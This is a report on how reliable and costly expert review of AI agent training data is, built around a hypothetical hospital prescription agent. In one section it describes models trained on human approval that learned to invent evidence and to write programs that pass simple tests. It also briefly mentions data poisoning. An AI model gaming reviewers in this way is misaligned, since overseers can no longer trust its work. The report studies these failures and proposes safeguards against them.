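MAST, an early and widely used classification, divides the failures of cooperating AI agents into 14 types. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes it as drawing on 200 records. MAST's developers reported agreement between annotators at a kappa of 0.88, but only after the annotators had repeatedly compared their labels and the team had refined the definitions. Reviewers using the list for the first time may agree less often.

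Later studies gave reviewers widely different tasks. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) and *CodeTracer* (2026) asked people to find the decisive error in a failed run, while *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) asked four experts whether cooperating agents had grounded what they told each other.

| Study | What people judged | Kappa | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAST | Type of failure | 0.88 | Annotators had helped to refine the definitions |
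| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Whether the agent finished its task | 0.77 to 0.88 | A yes-or-no question |
| *Failure as a Process* | Several labels for each failure | 0.78 to 0.94 | Both annotators started from the same AI draft |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Decisive error in customer service | 0.91 | An AI model suggested labels first |
| *TRAJDEBUG* | Decisive error in longer runs with more code | 0.67 | Excludes runs on which no two of the three annotators agreed |
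| *CodeTracer* | Decisive error in coding | 0.73 | The researchers did the annotation themselves |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Grounding of statements | 0.40 | One judgement among several |

The highest agreement figures come from short runs, simple questions or annotators who had already seen the same suggestion. Agreement was lower in *LongRCA Bench*, where annotators often chose different root-cause steps. They agreed only 66.1% of the time even on which agent or role was responsible.

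*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) presents 148 agent records with 841 labelled errors. The researchers hired four annotators with experience in software engineering. A first reading took 30 to 40 minutes per record, and four rounds of checking brought the total to nearly two hours. On 63 records, the checkers changed between 5% and 6% of the steps. The researchers took this as a sign of high agreement, but it is weaker evidence than that claim suggests.

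But the checkers were revising existing labels, so their judgments were not independent. Most steps also contained no error. If the 63 records were typical of the whole set, they contained about 330 faulty steps. The checkers changed about 62 steps, nearly a fifth of that number.

Madvil and colleagues still found inconsistencies when they used the dataset. In one record, the agent repeatedly called a tool with invalid arguments, and the annotators blamed the tool's step the first two times and the model's step the next two. The annotators also had to choose between "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance", whose definitions overlap so much that one skipped search received both labels. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which makes evaluation software, and were presenting a rival method, but their examples are specific enough for a reader to check. For a hospital, this kind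 of disagreement would matter less than a missed overdose, but it would still matter if the developer used the labels to correct particular steps.

### What did three experts miss in SWE-bench?

SWE-bench is a set of real software problems, and an agent's solution to each must pass programmed tests. Reviewing these tests resembles reviewing the reward for reinforcement learning, because both grade an agent's work. Some of the original tests rejected correct solutions, so in 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to find the sound problems. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

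The result was better but still flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team confirmed the faults they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. One set of tests failed any solution that didn't use a particular function name, which the instructions never mentioned. Another set tested for three repairs when the instructions asked for only one.

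OpenAI deliberately checked the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500. Even if the other 362 had no faults, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, still had faults after three expert reviews. Some of the later reviewers may have applied a stricter standard. The later reviewers could also use a strong model's repeated failures to decide where to look, which the first reviewers couldn't.

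OpenAI then recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The hospital should therefore have pharmacists review the grader before training, and again when good agents keep failing the same task.

### Why do reviewers miss errors?

Reviewers often have too little time for a thorough check. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, reviewers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, or ten minutes to judge a program. Even before the models were trained on human feedback, reviewers were wrong about 41% to 43% of the time on the passages and 31% on the programs. They tested each program with an average of only 2.4 simple cases.

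Reviewers approved more wrong answers after models were trained to win human approval. Wen and colleagues used RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which a model learns to produce output that people are likely to approve, to train small models to answer questions about passages and write programs. For the programs, they imitated human approval by rewarding a model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests. After training, reviewers approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although its accuracy had barely changed. On questions the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that reviewers approved rose by 24 points in the main passage experiment and 18 points for programs. The models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

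The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the reviewers were freelancers and students, so the size of the effect may differ for pharmacists and current models. The cause is likely to remain, though, because a model that learns from approval can exploit whatever its reviewers don't check. In the hospital, the summary's claim that the agent had checked kidney function could reassure a hurried reader in the same way.

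Professionals also defer to suggested answers, a tendency called automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict error rates in a clinic.

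*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that gives less cause for concern. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's report on a patient from the notes of those who had not, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. But these physicians could question and examine the patient, and the researchers did not deliberately insert wrong suggestions. A data reviewer's position is closer to the radiologists', because every trajectory already contains a proposed answer and the reviewer can't ask the patient anything.

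Reviewers are more likely to miss errors when the work is long or difficult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check. Adding an explanation doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. There is less direct evidence on fatigue among reviewers of agent data, but inspectors in other industries have long treated fatigue as a cause of missed defects.

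Some reviewers may also be passing the work to an AI model without saying so. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) calls this a growing threat to human feedback data. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), researchers paid online workers to write the morals of stories and discarded about 12% of the morals for being too similar to AI-generated ones. Similarity doesn't prove that a worker used AI, and the workers weren't licensed professionals, so the rate among pharmacists or lawyers could be much lower or higher. Software that detects AI writing would also be of little use when a reviewer only clicks "approve". If two reviewers secretly used the same model, they would share its mistakes and their kappa would probably rise.

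### Which remedies help?

A second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. If two pharmacists each catch 80% of dangerous doses and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But if neither knows about the hazard behind one dangerous dose in ten, the pair will catch about 89% instead of 96%, even though each still catches 80% alone. More reviewers with the same training would still miss those doses.

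A second reviewer must not see the first verdict before reaching their own. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had five engineers judge each task on their own before seeing an AI analysis of it. A hospital could do the same by hiding the agent's summary until the pharmacist has worked out the dose from the patient's record.

The rule for combining verdicts also matters. Three independent pharmacists who each catch 80% of dangerous doses would catch about 90% by majority vote. Two who send every objection to an adjudicator could catch 96%, if the adjudicator always upholds a correct objection. This creates extra work, because two pharmacists who each wrongly reject 5% of sound trajectories would together object to nearly 10%. Adjudication also cannot catch mistakes that both reviewers approve. For example, if both pharmacists compared eGFR with the threshold of 50, the rivaroxaban trajectory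 would never reach the adjudicator.

Planted errors can expose that shared blind spot if they are realistic. A pharmacist can catch a tenfold overdose just by paying attention, so a standard dose based on the wrong measure of kidney function is a better test of careful checking. Planted errors that popular AI models miss could also reveal reviewers who secretly use AI. The developer has to remove every trajectory with a planted error before training, or the agent will learn from it.

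Evidence is mixed on whether matching cases to reviewers' specialties helps. Borgohain and Mariathas found no effect on physicians' verdicts, but their test was weak because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded. The review of medical education reports that non-specialists and junior trainees accept wrong AI output more often. In the mammogram study, experience reduced the effect of wrong AI output but did not remove it. It seems sensible to give anticoagulant cases to a pharmacist who knows those drugs, but still to do the second review.

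Warnings can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Some physicians also saw a reminder of the model's general accuracy and a coloured rating of each piece of advice. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is useful but smaller than the losses in the mammogram study.

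Caseload limits are plausible but less well tested. A pharmacist who reviewed 20 trajectories in an eight-hour day would have 24 minutes for each, less than TRAIL's annotators needed for a first reading of records from other kinds of work. The hospital could plant errors throughout the day and lower the limit if pharmacists caught fewer of them in the afternoon.

Reviewers also need to be able to say that they are unsure. Wen and colleagues' payment scheme discouraged people from choosing 50% confidence, and HealthBench's graders had only two options. A pharmacist who must choose between "approve" and "reject" may approve a dose when the record is missing the patient's weight. With a third option, the pharmacist could note what is missing so that the developer knows what to fix.

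### Is it a mistake or a real difference of opinion?

Experts can disagree without either being wrong. Borgohain and Mariathas compared HealthBench cases that physicians had separately labelled by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was about the medicine itself, almost the same as in cases with no uncertainty (13.2%). One possible reason is that physicians who are unsure of the right treatment can still agree that a good answer should acknowledge the uncertainty.

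The result suggests that completing the record is a better first step than asking more experts to vote. It wouldn't resolve every disagreement, since these categories explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

An adjudicator can often tell whether facts or guidance can settle a disagreement by asking each reviewer for the fact or guideline behind the verdict. If one pharmacist approves 20 mg of rivaroxaban because the eGFR is 55 and another rejects it because creatinine clearance is 38, the dosing guidance settles the matter. If both have the same complete record, know the same guidance and still disagree about whether a frail patient who often falls should continue the drug, they probably have a real difference of opinion.

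| Cause of disagreement | Example | What to do with the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Wrong measure of kidney function | Correct or remove the trajectory, then search for the same fault elsewhere |
| Missing information | No recent weight | Add the information, or change the ending so that the agent asks for it or refers the patient |
| Unclear instructions | Reviewers interpret "check kidney function" differently | Rewrite the instruction and review the affected items again |
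| Professional disagreement | Whether the benefit of an anticoagulant outweighs the risk of bleeding | Keep both opinions and their reasons, and teach the agent to refer the decision |

When professionals reasonably disagree, a majority vote would mark the minority's view as an error. Borgohain and Mariathas favour keeping the full spread of opinions, so that a test can distinguish a wrong answer from one that fewer physicians support. In preference training, the developer could record that six pharmacists preferred one answer and four the other. A grader could accept either choice if the agent explained the risks.

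An agent that learns from contradictory examples may treat similar patients differently for no good reason. A hospital can avoid this by choosing one policy, as it already does for many treatments, and training the agent to follow it. The hospital should record the choice as local policy, with the date and the reasons, so that other hospitals don't mistake it for medical fact and reviewers know which trajectories to revisit if the policy changes.

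## What does expert review cost, and how does the cost grow?

If a review takes 20 minutes and a pharmacist costs $150 an hour, having one pharmacist review all 10,000 of the hypothetical hospital's trajectories would cost about $500,000. Reviewing a random sample of 299 would cost about $15,000. The cost of full review grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and longer trajectories and rarer specialists make each review more expensive. For a large AI lab, full review is a small expense compared with computing, but for a hospital building a modest agent, it could be the largest item in the budget.

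### What experts earn

Most published rates come from American job adverts, so the figures are in dollars. The highest recent rates are for lawyers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals and sells their work to AI labs, advertised up to $150 for finance experts in January, according to Fortune (2026). In July, InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) found that Mercor was offering financial advisers and accountants $90 to $150. Outsource Accelerator cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that dermatologists were earning $250 an hour.

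Rates in ordinary job adverts are often much lower than those reported in the news. *The AI Training Rate Card*, published by the job board AITraining.jobs, gives the median advertised rate for each of the main platforms on 4 December 2026. The table compares the highest and lowest of these medians with the rates in the news.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Rates in news reports |
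|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 | $250 for dermatologists |
| Law | $141 | $20 | Up to $400 for civil rights attorneys |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 | $90 to $150 for financial advisers |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 | Up to $120 |

Differences in where the platforms hire probably explain some of the gap, but not all of it. Even among roles open to US residents, one platform's median for law, medicine and finance combined was $300 and another's was $24. Adverts don't show how many hours of work people get. A hospital offered pharmacist reviews at the bottom of the range should ask to see the reviewers' licences.

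### What suppliers charge

A developer that hires reviewers through a supplier pays more than the reviewers earn. Mercor passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information. At that ratio, a pharmacist who earns $150 an hour costs the developer about $225. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 46% for 2027. It expects the increase to come from growth and a different mix of business, so hourly prices need not rise as much.

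Developers now often pay by the task. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before its margin. Mercor's prices range from $50 to $10,000 per task, and some labs may buy 50,000 tasks a month. Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group, and heard that $200 to $2,000 per task was typical. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. These prices are for writing a task and its grader, which takes much longer than reviewing a finished trajectory.

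Total spending is large and growing quickly. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About two-thirds of that, or roughly $400 million, would have gone to contractors. The Information also reports that Mercor's rival Handshake was earning nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, up from a rate of $550 million in January. Both companies are paid to write tasks and rubrics as well as check them, so spending on review alone must be lower.

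### How long does a review take?

Published review times vary from 20–30 minutes per trajectory in *Counsel* to nearly two hours per record in TRAIL, including repeated checks. At $150 an hour, TRAIL's process would cost almost $300 a record, or nearly $3 million for 10,000.

Commercial deadlines can be much tighter. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) retells the *Guardian*'s account of contractors who rated answers from Google's AI. One contractor's time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words was cut from 30 minutes to 15. Another had ten minutes per task. Such raters don't need a professional licence, and they were checking single answers.

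A prescription trajectory is shorter than most of TRAIL's records, but a pharmacist has to read the patient's record, work out creatinine clearance and compare the dose with the guidance. Twenty minutes per trajectory is a reasonable guess. To replace that guess with a measured figure, the hospital could time a few pharmacists on 50 trajectories each before it agrees a budget.

### A budget for the prescription agent

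The cost of a review programme is

cost = N × s × (m ÷ 60) × r × h + A + T

where

- N is the number of items;
- s is the share that people review;
- m is the number of minutes per review;
- r is the number of reviews per item;
- h is the hourly price;
- A is the cost of adjudication;
- T is the cost of training and managing the reviewers.

The table below assumes 20 minutes per review, including adjudication, and leaves out T. In the plans with two reviews, 20% of items go to adjudication, slightly below the 22.5% of cases on which HealthBench's physicians disagreed. The last column applies Mercor's ratio of pay to revenue.

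| Plan | Reviews, including adjudication | Expert hours | Cost at $150 an hour | Cost at $225 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 299 | 299 | 100 | $15,000 | $22,000 |
| Three-tier plan, one review | 2,098 | 699 | $105,000 | $157,000 |
| Three-tier plan, two reviews in the first tier | 3,898 | 1,299 | $195,000 | $292,000 |
| Every trajectory, one review | 10,000 | 3,333 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
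| Every trajectory, two reviews | 22,000 | 7,333 | $1.1 million | $1.65 million |

Each review costs $50 at the lower price, several times the £10 assumed in the earlier rule for single items. The anticoagulant review in that example would still be worth doing, since it prevented an expected loss of £80, but many reviews of lower-risk prescriptions would not be.

Training and management could add substantially to the cost. Suppose the hospital trains 12 pharmacists for a day each ($14,400), mixes in 500 trajectories with planted errors ($25,000 of reviewing time), and pays a senior pharmacist to run the project for 20 hours a week over six months ($78,000). That adds about $117,000, or 23%, to the cost of a single full review. Much of this spending would be necessary even for a small dataset, because someone would still have to write the instructions and settle questions.

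The hospital could use its own pharmacists, who might cost less per hour. But 3,333 hours is about two years of full-time work for one person, and the pharmacists would have that much less time for patient care.

### How does the cost grow?

With full review, ten times as many trajectories cost ten times as much. The sample needed to detect a defect rate of 1% barely grows with the batch and never has to exceed 299 trajectories, so the cost of sampling stays nearly flat. But 1% of a larger dataset is a larger number of dangerous examples. If the hospital wants to detect the presence of 100 bad trajectories in a dataset of any size, its sample has to grow with the dataset.

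| Trajectories | Full review, once | Sample to detect a 1% defect rate | Sample to detect 100 defective items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $500,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 100,000 | $5 million | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $50 million | $15,000 | $1.5 million |

The cheap sample is enough if the agent's behaviour depends on the share of bad examples. But the poisoning experiments found that the number of bad examples mattered more than their share, which supports using the expensive sample, at least for deliberate attacks. Each new supplier or kind of task also needs its own sample, which raises the cost.

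The length of tasks may soon affect the cost of review more than their number. Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that agents mostly don't yet train on tasks lasting more than ten hours, and that his company expects to build tasks that would take a person 100 or 1,000 hours. If reviewing a 100-hour task took ten hours, at $150 an hour, each review would cost $1,500, and 10,000 reviews would cost $15 million. Reviewers would also find it harder to remember what the agent had assumed early in the task.

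Rare expertise adds delay as well as cost. Human Resources Director mentions an advert for a physician with experience of primary care in Rwanda, a job few people will qualify for. Part of the hospital's data could need similarly rare expertise. Suppose 400 trajectories need two reviews each from a specialist in blood-clotting disorders who charges $250 an hour and has ten hours a week to spare. The bill would be manageable, at about $67,000, but the work would take 27 weeks. Paying more would shorten the wait only if it persuaded the specialist to work longer hours or brought in another one.

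### When is another review worth paying for?

Each extra review finds fewer errors than the one before because earlier reviews have caught the easiest ones. Suppose the 10,000 trajectories contain 100 dangerous doses, each pharmacist independently catches 80% of them, and an adjudicator upholds every correct objection.

| Review | Extra dangerous doses caught | Extra cost | Cost per extra dose caught |
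|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | $500,000 | $6,250 |
| Second, with adjudication | 16 | $600,000 | $37,500 |
| Third | About 3 | At least $500,000 | At least $156,000 |

Real reviewers miss some of the same errors, so the benefit falls faster than this. If ten of the 100 doses were ones that all the pharmacists would miss, the second review would catch about nine more and the third only one.

SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern, since many faults remained after three expert reviews. OpenAI's later reviewers found them by examining problems that a strong model kept failing. Knowing where to look probably helped more than a fourth general review would have.

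This is a reason to pay for second reviews selectively. In the three-tier plan, a second review of the 1,500 high-risk trajectories adds $90,000, including adjudication. A second review of all 10,000 would add $600,000, most of it for prescriptions where a mistake would do less harm.

### A few checked examples or many unchecked ones?

If a synthetic trajectory costs $1 to generate and $50 to review, a developer with $51,000 can have either 1,000 reviewed trajectories or 51,000 unreviewed ones.

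Some evidence supports the smaller set. Foody reports that an open model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6% after training on 1,800 tasks built with experts. But Mercor sells such tasks, and he doesn't compare them with a larger, cheaper set. In OpenAI's misalignment experiments, about 120 good examples of code largely corrected a model trained on 6,000 bad ones. Checking 120 examples at $50 each would cost $6,000. But that experiment tested the model's general behaviour, so it doesn't show that 120 correct prescriptions would teach an agent every dosing rule.

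The evidence for the larger set is that models tolerate some random error. Zhu and Kang found that making 10% of the answers wrong lowered a maths model's score by only about 1.5 points on average. Unchecked data could therefore be good value for teaching an agent to search a record or format a draft, where mistakes are scattered and harmless. It would be poor value for anticoagulant doses, where mistakes are likely to be systematic and more trajectories won't cancel them out.

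The developer can also combine the two approaches by using the 1,000 reviewed trajectories to estimate the error rate in the rest and to test the software that screens them.

### Is expert time a bottleneck or a small expense?

People who sell training tasks tend to argue that developers should spend more on them. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), whose company, Mechanize, builds tasks for reinforcement learning, make this argument in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assumed that a model would soon make 64 attempts at each task, that each attempt would use 500,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost $15. One training run would then use $480 of computing per task, and five runs would use $2,400. They argue that, when computing costs this much, it makes no sense to save money by buying a $100 task. They predicted that within about a year, labs would pay a few thousand dollars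 per task. Foody's example of customers paying $2,000 for a legal task suggests that this has happened, at least at the upper end of the market.

The estimate of $2,400 is open to dispute. It uses the price that customers pay for tokens, which includes the seller's profit, so a lab's own cost would be lower. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the computing cost of a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, although one reader replied that this was too low by a factor of 10 to 100. The relative cost of review depends on which estimate is right. Paying a pharmacist for an hour to check a task and its grader would add 6% to a computing cost of $2,400, but would cost 15 times as much as $10 of computing.

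The largest labs clearly spend less on expert data than on computing. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The two companies differ in size, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

Smaller developers, by contrast, can spend more on data than on computing. Foody says that training on the 1,800 tasks took about $500,000 of computing. At Barber and Denain's typical prices, the tasks would cost between $360,000 and $3.6 million. Imitation training widens the gap because the model learns from existing trajectories instead of making dozens of attempts at each task. If each of the hospital's trajectories had 20,000 tokens and training cost $10 per million tokens, one pass through all 10,000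 trajectories would cost $2,000, and full review would cost 250 times as much.

Expert review can delay a project even when it is a small expense, if the right people are scarce or hard to manage. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, says Mercor has more than five million experts in its network. Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026), two Mercor employees, report in *When you go from $2 million a month* that more than 30,000 contractors are active each week, which is under 1% of the network. Together, these contractors received over $2 million a day in May. By the summer, the daily total had passed $4 million, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is an average of about $133 per contractor, or an hour or two of work a day at professional rates.

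Even so, there seem to be enough experts overall for a project of the hospital's size. Foody reports 2.5 million hours of expert work in a single quarter, and a full review would need 3,333. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A researcher at a newer lab added that someone has to keep contractors motivated, verify who they are and make sure they aren't handing the work to an AI model. So except in rare specialties, projects that use medical, legal or financial data are more likely to be short of people who can run a good review than of experts willing to take part in one.

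### How working conditions affect quality

The pay attracts many professionals. In Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), one Mercor contractor told the columnist that they would never earn as much again, but others leave. An article in Human Resources Director describes a biology professor whose hours grew while her deadlines tightened, and whose supervisors gave feedback she found demoralising. A speech and language pathologist found that after about a week, a model no longer needed her corrections. She came to dislike what she was helping to build and took a job in sales.

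These individual accounts don't show how common such experiences are. But when experienced reviewers leave, the developer has to train replacements and measure their accuracy. Strict confidentiality agreements, which Advisor Perspectives says are usual, may make it harder for outsiders to learn how much time reviewers had or what instructions they followed.

Time pressure is a more direct threat to quality. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and a campaign group, lists it among American data workers' complaints, along with unpaid training time and unclear measures of performance. Cutting each review from 20 minutes to 10 would save the hospital $250,000. If the pharmacists then caught 60% of dangerous doses instead of 80%, another 20 of the 100 would reach the training data, a saving of $12,500 for each additional dose missed. A hospital would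 probably reject that trade-off if asked, but a supplier paid a fixed price per trajectory could make it without telling anyone. The hospital can prevent this in the contract by paying for time instead of completed items and by requiring the supplier to report how many planted errors its reviewers catch.

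## How far can automated screening replace expert review?

Automated screening can take over most of the reading, but there is little evidence that it can safely approve high-risk data on its own. Several agent projects published in 2026 used software to choose their training data, and agents trained on filtered data performed better than those trained on unfiltered data. Rare, serious mistakes are harder to screen out. In the hypothetical hospital example, a good screener would cut the cost of review by 87% but leave ten wrong doses among the 10,000 trajectories, and a follow-up sample would usually miss all ten.

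### What published pipelines do

Screening usually starts with rules that catch clearly defined faults, such as a tool call that software can't read, a missing step or a dose above a fixed maximum. What remains goes to an AI judge, a language model instructed to score another model's work or to accept or reject it.

*AgentDoG* (2026), the first version of the Shanghai laboratory's safety project, applied both layers to its generated trajectories and kept about 52% of them. For example, a trajectory labeled "unsafe" had to show the agent acting unsafely in its later steps.

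*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used AI models at every stage of producing training data for a guard, a model that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. One model played the agent, a simulator generated the tools' replies, and an AI reviewer rejected runs that were incomplete or lacked the intended risk. GPT-5.5 supplied all 75,180 safety labels, and the paper reports no human check of them. The guard still performed well across four tests. Attacks succeeded 7.1% of the time on average, compared with 23.0% for six other defences, although AI judges also decided some of those outcomes.

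In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues measured what each automated check contributes. AI agents attempted each generated task six times, three of them with a hint, and the task then had to pass five checks. About 53% of the tasks passed, some after revision. The researchers also generated data with one check missing at a time and trained the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to imitate each version.

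| Training data | Average score on four tests |
|---|---|
| All five checks | 31.86 |
| Without: at least one of the six attempts succeeds | 29.26 |
| Without: an AI judge keeps its verdict when told the opposite | 27.91 |
| Without: at least one attempt without a hint fails | 26.37 |
| Without: the task doesn't count as complete before anyone starts | 24.08 |
| Without: the grading program and two AI judges agree on all six attempts | 22.56 |
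| No training on these data | 22.25 |

Without the agreement check, training produced almost no improvement. One of the four tests came from the same pipeline, which could exaggerate the effect, but the result was similar on the other three, where the model trained without this check averaged 28.8, slightly below the untrained model's 29.5. The smaller differences in the table are less certain because the main imitation set had only 100 trajectories, and on some individual tests the model did better with a check missing.

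*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) is closer to high-risk work. It trains an agent to hand parts of a task to helper agents and give each one only the tools and files it needs. GLM-5.2 generated 4,413 trajectories, then judged them itself and accepted 2,871 (65%). Training on the accepted trajectories raised the precision of the agent's tool permissions from 59.9% to 73.3%, whereas training on a random selection lowered it to 57.7%.

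These results are good evidence for screening data automatically instead of using everything a model generates. They don't show how automated screening compares with expert review, because neither experiment tested data chosen by experts.

Automated screening can fully replace expert review when a correct answer already exists. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check mathematical solutions and kept a checking record only if its verdict matched the known result. No mathematician had to read the records, although a correct verdict could still rest on bad reasoning. Prescription requests rarely come with a known correct answer, so a pharmacist often has to supply one.

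### What people found after the machines had finished

*HINTBench* left the final decision to people. After rules and AI models had screened the generated trajectories, three annotators independently reviewed 1,147 of them. All three accepted 685 (60%), all three rejected 131 (11%), and they disagreed about the other 331. *HINTBench* discarded every trajectory that any annotator had rejected.

At least one in nine of the machine-screened trajectories was therefore bad enough that three people independently rejected it. The dataset is used for testing, which helps explain the extra care, since a wrong label would distort every later score. *AgentDoG* similarly used software to approve its training data but brought in experts for its test data. A hospital has good reason to check training data on anticoagulant doses as carefully as test data.

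Three trained evaluators also did better than the models on the test. They correctly classified 93.1% of the synthetic runs as safe or unsafe, compared with 84.5% for the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was wider for finding the risky steps and naming the type of fault, where the evaluators scored 73 out of 100 and no model reached 40. The evaluators had trained alongside the annotators, which probably helped them, and newer models may do better.

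A screening model built for one dataset can also fail on another. One version of the AgentDoG guard classified 73.3% of the HINTBench runs correctly, but labeling every run unsafe would have scored 74.6%. The guard raised so many false alarms that it could not usefully separate good runs from bad. General models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, GPT-5.4, which also wrote the reasoning in the project's training examples, classified 93.3% of the runs in an older test correctly, but only 73.7% of 1,000 audited runs in a newer one. A hospital should therefore test an AI judge on the hospital's own prescriptions before relying on a published score.

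### Why two agreeing judges can both be wrong

Developers often check one AI judge against another. In *From Procedures to Permissions*, GPT-6 Sol agreed with GLM-5.2's decisions on 91% of 100 randomly chosen trajectories. Wang and colleagues compared their grading programs with the majority verdict of several AI judges on 100 attempts and found 95% agreement (kappa = 0.90).

These figures show that the results don't depend much on the choice of judge, but not that the judges are right. When two judges give opposite yes-or-no verdicts, one of them must be wrong, so disagreement on 9% of items means that their error rates total at least 9%. Agreement on the other 91% sets no upper limit on either rate, because both judges could be wrong about any of those items.

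Language models learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same misconceptions, such as treating eGFR as creatinine clearance. A sample of 100 is too small to reveal much about rare faults.

Automated judges can give similar scores that are all far from the experts'. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026), three leading models scored answers to diagnostic cases using the physicians' own rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 57% and GPT-5 gave 59%, while the physicians' average was 74%.

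Developers also worry that an AI judge will favour its own writing. Buckley and colleagues tested the three models for this on four clinical tasks and found no systematic self-preference. The bigger risk is probably that a model makes the same mistake when writing and judging. A model that uses the wrong measure of kidney function when it writes a trajectory is likely to accept that measure when it judges one, even if it doesn't favour its own writing. The trajectories about permissions are exposed to this risk because GLM-5.2 both wrote and judged them.

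Using judges from different developers helps only if they make different mistakes. Giving one of them the dosing guidance and a creatinine clearance calculator would probably help more, because its verdict would then rest on information the others lack. Wang and colleagues challenged a judge by telling it the opposite of its verdict. This tests whether the judge changes its answer under pressure, so a judge that held firmly to a wrong answer would pass.

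### How well do AI judges match doctors?

AI judges are already common in medical research. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies that used them, 54 of which concerned clinical decision support.

Buckley and colleagues assembled 9,217 physician scores from seven studies. They compared how often AI judges agreed with physicians to how often physicians agreed with one another. The table shows the best of three leading commercial models on each task.

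| Cases | Agreement between physicians | Best model's agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching cases (NEJM Healer) | 77% | 82% |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% |
| Published case conferences (*New England Journal of Medicine*) | 92% | 87% |
| Decisions about managing patients | 95% | 84% |

On three of the five tasks, the best model matched the physicians (Claude Opus 4.6 on the first two and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the third). The gap was largest in managing patients, the task most like prescribing, but correcting for chance agreement narrowed it. The choice of judge made a large difference on the landmark cases, where Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians 68% of the time, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed only 28% to 30% of the time.

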